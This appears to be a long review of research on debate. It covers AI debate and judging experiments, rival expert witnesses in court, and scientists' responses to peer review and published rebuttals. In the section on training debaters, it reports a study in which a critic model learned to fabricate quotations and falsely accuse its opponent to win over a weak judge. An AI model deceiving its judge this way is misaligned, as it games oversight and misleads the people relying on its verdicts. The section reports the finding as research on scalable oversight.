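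Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In panels of three, they gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges with the right answer gave way even though they had reported more confidence.

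The wrong arguments may have been more persuasive, or the judges may have held false beliefs more firmly because of how the researchers induced them. Chance could also explain the difference in the panels of three (p = 0.22). The pattern reversed when panels mixed different models and personalities. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. People showed no clear tendency either way, with 4.7% switching to the right answer and 5.5% to the wrong one when they discussed a debate.

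### Contested claims about COVID-19

Few people feel strongly about supersonic aircraft, so these beliefs may have been easy to change. In one study in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues had 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judge 448 debates and 448 consultancies about COVID-19 claims. Judges could question the AI debaters, who had scientific sources to cite. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks.

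Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy in the mainstream group, but less than five points higher among sceptics, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

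People with mainstream views who began with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when an unopposed consultant argued against it. Overall, they switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

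The study is a weaker test of entrenched error than its subject suggests. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were right on 62.0% of the claims they later heard debated, and people with mainstream views were right on 64.2%. General scepticism about COVID-19 was therefore a poor predictor of who would be wrong on a particular claim. In Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment, people with a false general belief were right on 20.0% of claims beforehand, and people with a true one on 61.7%.

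### When debaters must know more than the judge

An opponent who understands the question no better than the judge has little to contribute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI model proposed a solution, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, so neither model had to defend a falsehood. The judge could see the whole problem.

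In three of the five combinations of models tested, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the proposer. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from recognising wrong ones.

In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about equally good. Judges in the successful combinations also treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In one of the unsuccessful combinations, judges who reached the right verdict had usually checked the solution themselves when there was no critic. When there was one, they did so in less than a third of cases and mostly summarised what the critic had said.

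Elasky and colleagues tested only five combinations, and they could not separate the effect of the critic's knowledge from that of the judge's willingness to check, because three combinations had both and the other two had neither. Both explanations are plausible for people too. A company that hires a second accountant gains little if the accountant knows no more than the manager, or if the manager stops checking the books once the accountant arrives.

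The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds were no better than one. These judges benefited mainly from hearing a competent second opinion. Human judges may benefit more from later rounds, since some in the 2023 experiment went wrong because they stopped after the opening statements.

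Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters know more than the judge, but not so much more that the judge cannot follow them. That would fit the poor results from the smallest AI judges and from judges nearly as capable as the debaters. It fits the human results less well, because people who knew almost nothing about the topics still improved. None of these experiments varied the knowledge gap while holding everything else constant.

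### Training debaters to win

In most of these experiments, researchers took existing AI models and told them to debate. They can also train a model by rewarding it each time the judge picks its side. If the judge is usually right, this rewards good arguments. But it also rewards the debater for causing any mistakes the judge predictably makes.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made models less likely to exploit the judge than the standard method did. But when the researchers weakened the judge, one critic learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse its opponent of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Extra rounds of debate helped the weak judge more than they helped a stronger one, but the weak judge's verdicts still became less reliable as training went on.

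Human debaters who argue the same subject every week also learn which jokes and statistics, including misleading ones, win votes, while an audience that hears only one debate has no such chance to learn.

### What carries over to human experts

The judge's position is the part of these experiments that most resembles debate among human experts. People who cannot check a claim about quantum computers face much the same problem whether the speakers are AI models or physicists. Mercier expected lay listeners to gain little from brief contact with experts, but Carro and colleagues found a modest improvement after debates of at most 600 words. People still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time.

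The value of having an opponent probably also carries over to AI debaters. Michael and colleagues found that an opponent helped when the debaters were human, as we would expect from Milgrom and Roberts's model. In both the experiment and the model, the judge must be able to trust the evidence once someone presents it.

In most of the experiments, one side argued for an answer that the researchers knew was false. The developers of these AI models had trained them to be honest, and Khan and colleagues note that this may make them worse at defending falsehoods, which would give the truth an advantage it lacks elsewhere. In a dispute between experts, both sides usually believe what they say, and an expert who is mistaken can be as fluent and confident as one who is right.

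Unlike AI models, experts also have careers and reputations to protect. The fear of public correction may keep them from making careless claims, but also from conceding a point, and listeners may pay more attention to a famous name than to the argument. Because the models kept to their assigned sides, the experiments also cannot show whether experts who argue with each other would change their own minds.

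These experiments differ from open scientific disputes most in their questions. The answer to every question was already in a story, a scientific source or a set of solutions, and the debater on the right side could often point to it. In an open dispute, the decisive evidence may not exist yet, and the side that can quote more of the available evidence may still be wrong.

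## Experiments on opposing expert witnesses in court

In many American trials, each side hires its own expert, and the two testify before jurors who often cannot check what either says. Courts rely on this contest to expose bad science. Psychologists have tested whether experts remain objective when one side hires them, and whether jurors can tell which expert to believe.

### What the law expects from rival experts

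The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), in which two families sued the maker of a morning-sickness drug that they blamed for their children's birth defects. The Court made trial judges responsible for admitting only scientific evidence that is reliable and relevant. A judge can consider whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed the research and accept it, and how often the method gives wrong answers. The Court relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions to deal with evidence that was "shaky but admissible".

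*Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* describes a paradox in the use of opposing experts. Courts call experts because judges and jurors lack specialist knowledge, then ask the same judges and jurors to decide which expert is right. The American judge Learned Hand raised the problem in 1901.

The main alternative is inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge helps to produce the evidence and can also appoint the expert. It prevails in continental Europe, Japan and Latin America (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022, *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*). Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) warn against overstating the contrast, because they think the real differences lie in narrower matters, such as how the parties obtain evidence from each other before trial and how the court examines witnesses. Experiments therefore compare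 simplified versions of the two systems.

### Experts who lean toward the side that hired them

Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of experts' judgments to lean toward the side that hired them. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) discuss evidence from American cases about whether to confine sexually violent offenders for longer, in which experts for the state had given offenders much higher scores on a checklist of psychopathic traits than experts for the defence had.

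This doesn't prove that being hired changed anyone's judgment, because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them. If harsh scorers mostly work for prosecutors and lenient ones for defence lawyers, the two groups' scores will differ even if every expert would have given the same score whichever side hired them.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues assigned experts to sides at random instead of letting lawyers choose them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Harsh scorers were therefore about as likely to end up on one side as on the other, so any large difference between the groups had to come from the experts' beliefs about who had hired them.

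The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. On the psychopathy checklist, a clinician rates traits such as lack of remorse. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending from facts such as age and past convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if allegiance had no effect.

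Otzipka and Volbert (2026) point out in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the effect was clearer on the checklist, which leaves more to the expert's judgment. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* notes that 30 is the usual threshold for concern on the checklist. A gap of six points can therefore matter, although courts also consider other evidence.

The researchers sent the participants their scores and asked them who was most vulnerable to this bias. Experts in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys with similar results, in which evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and thought that willpower and introspection could correct it.

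### What causes allegiance

Otzipka and Volbert list three possible causes. Experts may feel they have joined a team, they may unconsciously give more attention to evidence that helps their side, or they may depend on that side for money. The experts in Murrie's experiment had not met a real client and had no long-term income at stake, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In *Adversarial Allegiance* (2016), Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 specialists in how questioning affects witnesses to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated sexual abuse case. They varied which side had hired the specialist and whether the officer's questions were highly suggestive. When the questions were highly suggestive, specialists on both sides planned to focus on points that helped the defence. When the interview was better, those hired by the prosecution planned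 to say more that favoured the prosecution, while those hired by the defence still concentrated on flaws. McAuliff and Arter suggest that most real interviews are neither very good nor very bad, so experts may often favour the side that hires them.

Which side hired the specialists affected what they planned to talk about, but did not significantly change their ratings of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality. Otzipka and Volbert found the same pattern among 159 German psychologists and psychology students who assessed an abuse allegation. Those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the allegation than those working for the prosecution, but the two groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly.

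An opposing expert can counter selective testimony by supplying the points the first expert left out, much as rival parties do in Milgrom and Roberts's model. A biased score is harder to correct. If one psychologist reports a score of 31 and the other reports 25, jurors may have no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

The cause of allegiance is still uncertain. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier research teams that gave participants letters from lawyers on opposite sides, and only one team produced allegiance this way. *Empirical Test of Adversarial Allegiance* (2024) also calls the underlying mechanisms unclear.

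### Why a second expert can make jurors doubt both

An opposing expert can make jurors more sceptical or more sensitive. Jurors who become more sceptical trust expert testimony less, whether or not it is sound. Jurors who become more sensitive get better at trusting sound testimony more than flawed testimony. Suppose jurors in two trials are each 70% confident in an expert, but one expert relies on a good study and the other on a bad one. If opposing testimony lowers confidence in the expert with the bad study to 30% and leaves confidence in the other at 70%, the jurors have become more sensitive. If it lowers both to 50%, they have only become more sceptical. Average confidence is 50% in both cases, so an experiment has to vary the quality of the study to distinguish the two effects.

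The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested the effect of opposing experts in 2008. Mock jurors read a transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence, and the researchers varied the quality of the expert's methods. Some jurors read no opposing testimony, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert, who criticised the defence expert's methods in one version but not in another.

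Opposing testimony made jurors sceptical of both experts and no better at spotting the flawed research. Jurors also voted guilty more often, even when the defence expert's testimony was valid, and whether or not the prosecution expert had discussed methods. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same general scepticism in studies that included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. She also tried several ways to improve the opposing testimony, with inconclusive results.

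Kovera reviews this research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. She reports that opposing testimony made jurors question whether scientists generally accepted the research at issue, which led them to doubt both experts. A party that can afford a rival expert can often find one, so disagreement between two experts in court is weak evidence of how divided scientists are. Still, the jurors' reaction is understandable if they cannot follow the dispute.

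In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera notes that experts identify the flaws in flawed research when a lawyer asks them to testify against it. The problem seems to be that jurors hear the criticism but have trouble judging how much it matters.

Judges and lawyers also have trouble telling sound research from flawed research. In one experiment, judges were as likely to admit a psychologist's study of sexual harassment at work when it had serious design flaws as when it was sound. When lawyers considered the same material, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it, regardless of its quality. They also questioned the design of the sound version as often as that of the flawed ones.

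When a lawyer who understood the science asked about a missing control group during cross-examination, jurors recognised the problem. Similar questioning did not help them recognise an unreliable psychological test or a study that failed to measure what it was supposed to.

In one experiment, opposing testimony did make jurors more sensitive to flaws in a study. The second expert used a visual demonstration to show them, step by step, what the flaws were and why they undermined the conclusion. The opposing expert's task may therefore include teaching jurors how to judge the criticism.

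### When competing advisers helped

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, reached a more favourable view of competition. They gave students maths problems with two possible answers and one minute to choose. Students in the control group worked alone. In the other groups, two students saw the right answer and then advised the rest. One adviser earned 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for each who answered wrongly. Listeners knew the advisers had opposite interests but didn't know which one was paid for correct answers.

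| What the advisers faced | Estimated gain over working alone (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the competition | 14 |
| A $1 penalty for lying | 51 |
| A $15 penalty for lying | 56 |
| A 50% chance that the experimenter would correct a lie | 23 |
| The same chance, plus a $1 penalty if caught | 46 |
| Certain correction of any lie | 54 |
| A free exchange of reasons | 44 |

Competition alone may have had no effect, because the margin of error for the 14-point gain includes zero. Listeners did benefit when both advisers named the right answer. They seem to have assumed that opponents who agreed were telling the truth, which was nearly always correct. The smallest penalty worked about as well as the largest, although an adviser who fooled eleven listeners could earn $5.50.

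The exchange of reasons most resembles a debate. Each adviser had three chances to give a reason and respond to the other adviser, and the listeners then read a transcript. The hostile adviser always lied and the friendly one always told the truth, so listeners had only the reasons to help them decide whom to believe. Some of the 44-point gain may come from people answering questions they would otherwise have left blank, since a blank counted as not being right. But the listeners also earned more money, and leaving a question blank cost them nothing.

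In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), Boudreau and McCubbins found that exchanging reasons closed the gap between students with high and low scores on a standard maths test. It did not close the gap between easy and difficult problems, which penalties and corrections closed only in some cases.

Levett and Kovera's jurors had never studied the research method, so they could not work through it to find the mistake, as a student can with two conflicting solutions to a maths problem. A penalty for lying may also do little to reduce adversarial allegiance, because an expert whose judgment has shifted without their noticing is not lying.

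### Competition against questioning by the court

Michael Block and colleagues (2000) compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Participants played two parties and a referee who had to decide between them. The party who deserved to lose had damaging information. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the questioning and the referee only listened. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning and the parties were witnesses.

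According to Guerra and colleagues, the result depended on what the deserving party knew. If that party had no idea what the other was hiding, the inquisitorial version revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. If the deserving party had some hint of it, the adversarial version did better on both measures. Similarly, a house buyer who has noticed a stain on the ceiling knows to ask the seller about the roof, but one who hasn't may never ask.

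*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that when the decisive fact never came out, inquisitorial referees were more accurate than adversarial ones. Shin's argument about the parties' silence predicts the opposite. Adversarial referees were more likely to split the disputed money equally, which limits the size of a mistake but denies the deserving party a full award.

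An earlier experiment favours the adversarial approach on a different measure, the influence of prior bias. In 1972 the psychologist John Thibaut and colleagues had either one person or two people on opposing sides present the facts of a case. Decision-makers who began with a bias were less influenced by it when they heard two presenters.

### Court-appointed experts, panels and concurrent evidence

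The simplest response to adversarial allegiance is for the court to appoint the expert. The expert then hasn't been hired to help one side, but there may also be no opponent to notice a mistake. In the model in *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts*, judges may rely on the expert's work and make too little effort themselves, and may appoint experts more often than is worth the cost. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, the group who believed the court had retained them gave credibility ratings that did not differ significantly from the others', which is little evidence that court appointment would change an expert's conclusion. Giving experts a structured method for comparing rival explanations also did not significantly change their ratings or their choice of evidence.

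In concurrent evidence, which lawyers also call hot-tubbing, the opposing experts testify together and question each other. They usually identify beforehand where they agree and disagree. The method came from Australia. The Expert Institute's *‘Hot-Tubbing’ Expert Witnesses* says that American courts have used it only in cases without a jury. Its supporters hope that experts will exaggerate less when a colleague can reply at once.

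Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested whether concurrent testimony reduces experts' allegiance to their own side. Clinicians and advanced students judged whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Some prepared ordinary adversarial testimony, while others wrote a joint report with an opposing expert and testified concurrently. The concurrent experts showed as much allegiance as the others, and it did not fade as the case went on. Across both kinds of testimony, prosecution experts rated the defendant much more responsible than defence experts did, by 1.87 standard deviations.

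That figure is not comparable with the 0.85 in Murrie's experiment because Perillo and colleagues placed people on the side that their existing attitudes favoured, so the gap includes opinions they held before they were hired. Only 48 of the original 93 participants completed the testimony stage, and a sample that small could miss a moderate benefit. The experiment also concerned the experts' own judgments, so concurrent evidence might still help a judge by showing where two experts disagree, even if neither changes their mind.

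Valerie Hans, a legal scholar, also proposes helping jurors by letting them take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial, and by giving them tutorials on the science. The success of the visual demonstration is some evidence that the tutorials might help.

Another approach is to keep experts from knowing which side hired them. *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 580 scientists, who estimated the probability that a burglary suspect had used a certain stairwell. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, but 88% of those who answered without help got it wrong. Experts assigned to the prosecution, the side the evidence favoured, made larger errors than those assigned to the defence. Experts who didn't know their side did no better than those who knew it.

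Giving experts the conclusion of an independent panel worked better. Before the experiment, twelve scientists with doctorates had worked on the problem separately and then exchanged their answers and reasoning anonymously. After two rounds, all twelve had the right answer. Other experts made fewer errors when the researchers gave them this answer. The test favoured panels because the problem had a mathematical solution and this panel had found it. A panel that agreed on a wrong answer might mislead other experts just as easily.

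## How scientists respond to criticism in peer review and in print

Peer review, in which researchers assess a colleague's paper or grant application, offers better conditions for argument than a jury trial. A scientist who answers a reviewer is defending their own work, whereas an expert witness argues for a client. The reviewer also usually knows enough to follow the answer. Reviewers often record one score before hearing a reply or talking to each other and another afterwards, so researchers can see whose scores changed.

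### Replies to reviewers at a machine-learning conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Three to five reviewers usually rate each paper 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The authors then have about two weeks to reply, and reviewers can change their ratings. The conference's website overwrites the first ratings, but Yang, Wei and Pei (2025) describe an archive that keeps them in *Paper Copilot*. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings before and after the authors' replies in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*.

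| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both ratings | 26,878 | 46,353 |
| Rating rose | 4,666 (17.4%) | 10,728 (23.1%) |
| Rating fell | 359 (1.3%) | 640 (1.4%) |
| Rating stayed the same | 21,853 (81.3%) | 34,985 (75.5%) |
| Reviewer took part in the discussion | 39.6% | 50.5% |
| Average rating before and after | 4.86, then 5.14 | 4.78, then 5.15 |

Three quarters of the ratings in 2025 stayed the same, but some of those reviewers had no argument to consider, because authors answered only 73% of reviews. Among the reviews they answered, about 30% of ratings rose, compared with about 22% in 2024. When the reviewer also took part in the discussion, about 40% rose in 2025, though some reviewers may have written only to say that they were raising their rating.

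In 2025, ratings rose about 17 times as often as they fell. Authors can add experiments and revise the paper during the discussion, so a higher second rating may reflect a better paper rather than a mistake in the first rating. Authors also argue for acceptance unopposed unless a reviewer chooses to answer them.

The most common change was from 5 to 6, the two borderline ratings. Even small changes affected which papers ranked highest. ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions, and nearly 20% of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the replies fell out of that group afterwards.

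### Argument or social pressure

Reviewers at ICLR can read each other's reviews as well as the authors' replies. Kargaran and colleagues found that the best predictors of a reviewer raising a rating were a low first rating from that reviewer and high ratings from the others. Ratings also tended to rise when authors gave clarifications backed by evidence and to stay the same when they gave vague defences, but these were weaker predictors. The average gap between reviewers' ratings of the same paper shrank by 10% in 2024 and 9% in 2025.

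Reviewers may have been conforming to the majority. But if three colleagues admire a paper, that is also evidence that it is good, and people who write good papers probably have better answers to criticism. Many ratings changed within an hour of the reviews' release, mostly upward. The authors had hardly had time to reply, so at least some reviewers were probably responding to each other. Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see the other ratings, and they caution that their results show only correlations.

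Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, describe similar results from a 2018 conference on computational linguistics. A reviewer's final score depended largely on their first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. The authors' replies had a small but statistically significant effect. About 13% of scores changed, which probably affected the acceptance of 6.6% of the papers.

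Authors often complain that reviewers cling to their first impressions. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking 108 researchers to review an invented paper. Some saw a chart that had apparently frozen, which made the paper's method seem to improve results by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale. After these reviewers had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical fault and showed them the working chart, in which the improvement was 0.4 points. The other reviewers saw the working chart from the start.

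Reviewers who saw the frozen chart initially scored the paper's results lower than those who saw the working one. A randomly chosen reviewer from the working-chart group would give a higher score than one from the frozen-chart group 64% of the time, counting ties as half. After the correction this figure was 49%, so the reviewers seem to have adjusted fully, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight reluctance to change scores. The correction was also indisputable, and nobody had to admit to a mistake. A reviewer who has called a proof unconvincing is in a more awkward position when its author insists that it is fine.

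Another worry is that the first reviewer to speak sways the others. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested this at a large machine-learning conference in 2020 and reported the results in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020). They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the borderline papers in the experiment, and the least favourable reviewer for the rest. They found no evidence that the choice affected which papers the conference accepted.

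### Panels that agree with themselves but not with each other

Researchers can test indirectly whether discussion makes reviewers more accurate by having several groups discuss the same work separately. They cannot check accuracy directly because nobody knows the true merit of a paper or a grant application, but if discussion helps each group find it, the groups' verdicts should move closer together. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an early test of this kind from 2000, in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs.

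Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, did the same for grant applications. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and split them into four mock panels. The panels shared a pool of 25 real cancer research applications, most of which went to several panels. As at the NIH, three members of a panel read each application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the stronger half of its applications, and every member gave each of these a final score.

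Pier and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, one can measure disagreement as the average squared difference between two scores. Suppose this is 1 for two scores given to the same application and 4 for two scores picked at random from all applications. Alpha is then 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. It is 1 if reviewers agree completely, 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance, and negative if they agree less than that. By convention, researchers call scores reliable if alpha is at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.67 and 0.80.

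| Scores | Average alpha within panels | Alpha between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Before they met, the reviewers agreed little more than they would have by chance. Discussion brought the members of each panel much closer together, but afterward the panels agreed with each other no more than they would have by chance. One application had an average score of 3 in each of two panels before discussion. Afterward, the assigned reviewers' average was 5 in one panel and still 3 in the other, so the applicant's score depended on which panel reviewed the application.

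Videos of the meetings show how this could happen. In the panel that ended at 5, all three assigned reviewers announced a 4. The chair remarked that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to 5. The chair had added no new information about the research, only a view of what a 4 should mean. Pier and colleagues call such exchanges score calibration talk. Agreeing on what a 4 means makes a panel more consistent, but another panel may agree on a different meaning. In Carnes and Pier's *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), the more the members of each panel converged on an application's score, the more the panels tended to diverge from one another.

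NIH rules partly explain the rise in agreement within panels. Members who have not reviewed an application are expected to keep their final scores within the range that the assigned reviewers announce, or tell the panel if they go outside it. The rise in agreement among the assigned reviewers, from 0.09 to 0.55, is therefore better evidence of a real change. The comparison between panels is imprecise because only twelve applications were discussed in more than one panel. These were also relatively strong applications, which are hard to rank.

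A larger comparison in Finland gave a similar result. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 medical proposals. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa between the panels' scores was 0.23 after discussion, and also 0.23 when the researchers instead averaged each panel's two individual reviews of each proposal. The estimates have wide margins of error, but there is no sign that the meetings made the scores more reliable.

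Reviewers do not always disagree this much. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European funding scheme, reports high agreement among experts both before and after they met. When agreement is already high, discussion can add little.

Panel discussions affect which grant proposals get funded. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) examined 1,395 NIH applications and found that about 13% had a good final score that differed enough from the preliminary one to matter for funding. Applications near the line moved most. Of those in the second-best of four bands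 before the meeting, 34% rose to the top band, 37% stayed where they were and 29% fell. In Gallo and colleagues' survey, 70% of reviewers thought discussion was useful for clarifying differences of opinion. They may be right, even if another panel would have resolved the same differences another way.

### What reviewers do when they see only scores

Reviewers in a panel discussion hear each other's reasons but also face social pressure. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues removed the reasons and most of the pressure. They had 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools review 47 short research proposals online and anonymously. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores, gave no arguments for them, and placed the whole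 range above or below the reviewer's own score.

Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of these cases, nearly always by a single point and in all but one case toward the invented scores. In a small control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again and none changed them, so the invented scores caused the changes. The awards depended only on the first scores, so the deception did not affect who won.

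Other experts' scores are normally evidence, so reviewers who changed their own scores after seeing them were not necessarily being weak, and those who ignored several unanimous colleagues probably should have changed theirs. Misha Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education (*Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, 2019) he was more concerned that some groups changed their scores more than others with similar expertise.

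The researchers ranked reviewers by h-index, the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Those in the top tenth changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the others, after adjustment for career stage, confidence and other factors. Better judgment does not seem to justify this reluctance, because reviewers with a higher h-index did not give first scores that were noticeably closer to the average of the other real reviewers' scores. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, although their reviews were of similar average quality by the same measure.

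Reviewers also lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. If panels behave the same way, supporters of a project that divides opinion will tend to lower their scores more often than its critics raise theirs. That could favour cautious projects even if every panel member wants to fund bold ones.

Invented scores alone can shift reviewers' ratings this much, so convergence among reviewers is poor evidence that they have persuaded each other. Arguments may still have an effect, but Teplitskiy and colleagues had no group that saw arguments, so they could not compare the effect of arguments with that of scores.

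### What happens after a published rebuttal

Criticism in a journal is slower and more careful than in a panel discussion. The critic can reanalyse the data, the original authors can reply, and the whole field can read both. In *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (2011), Banobi and colleagues looked at seven prominent papers that other scientists had formally rebutted. The originals received 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals, and citations to the originals did not fall after the rebuttals appeared. Researchers who cited an original without mentioning its rebuttal nearly always accepted the original's claims.

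Seven papers are a small sample, and the critics may sometimes have been wrong. But Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2023) found much the same in economics, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* They examined comments that challenged earlier papers and appeared in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, between 2010 and 2020. Economists rarely cited the comments. They kept citing the original papers as often as before, even when a comment had identified a serious problem. When surveyed, critics and original authors often disagreed about whether the original finding still stood.

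Citations are an indirect measure of belief, since people may cite a paper for its theory or because everyone else does. In *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (2025), Buchner, Rose and colleagues therefore asked economists and other specialists directly about one famous dispute. In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson published evidence that good institutions, such as secure property rights, make countries richer. They argued that Europeans settled in larger numbers and built better institutions in colonies where fewer of them died of disease. Early death rates could therefore help separate the effect of institutions on wealth from the effect of wealth on institutions.

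In 2012 David Albouy objected that "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" had no local death rates for 36 of its 64 countries and used figures from other countries instead. He also objected that many of the rates came from soldiers on campaign, who lived in worse conditions than soldiers in barracks. When he dropped the borrowed figures and adjusted for the campaigns, the paper's result was no longer statistically significant. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson replied in the same journal that historical records supported the borrowed figures and that Albouy's finding depended largely on the Gambia.

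Twelve years later, Buchner and colleagues gave 352 specialists summaries of all three papers and asked which side they agreed with more. About 38% leaned toward the original authors, 51% leaned toward Albouy and 11% favoured neither. Only about a tenth of the people invited through citation records took part, so the exact split may not represent the field. Still, the answers ranged from full agreement with one side to full agreement with the other.

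This is partly because many specialists did not know the criticism well. They rated their familiarity with the original paper at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 42 for Albouy's comment and 35 for the reply. But even after reading the summaries, most of those who already knew the original paper said it convinced them as much as before, while 20% said it convinced them less and 8% said it convinced them more.

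The specialists overwhelmingly agreed that institutions matter for development, but their opinions on the argument about settler deaths were spread almost evenly from agreement to disagreement. An economist could therefore accept much of Albouy's criticism and still cite the 2001 paper for its broad conclusion, which may be one reason rebuttals have so little effect on citations.

Buchner and colleagues see the dispute as an example of what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenters' regress. To know whether a check on a result was done properly, one needs to know what a proper check would find, which is the question in dispute. Albouy thought removing the borrowed death rates corrected the analysis, while the original authors thought it threw away good information.

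### New data compared with new arguments

Scientists seem more willing to change their minds when a critic brings new data. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid and colleagues asked research psychologists how large they thought certain psychological effects were, then asked again after four large projects had repeated the original experiments with new participants. The psychologists changed their estimates in line with the new results, by about as much as they had predicted.

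They still changed their estimates less than they should have under Bayes' rule if they trusted the new results. For example, suppose a small study finds that a training course raises test scores by 10 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 4. A much larger study then finds a rise of 1 point, with a standard error of 1. If both studies are sound, each should be weighted by 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives weights of 1/16 and 1. The combined estimate is about 1.5 points, so a psychologist who lowered their estimate from 10 points to 5 would have changed their mind a good deal, but much less than the evidence justified.

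McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that psychologists became more critical of a replication when its result threatened their view, or that personal investment in an effect made them less willing to update their beliefs. These results are more encouraging than the citation records, and they fit the experiment with the frozen chart, in which reviewers adjusted fully once they saw the correct data.

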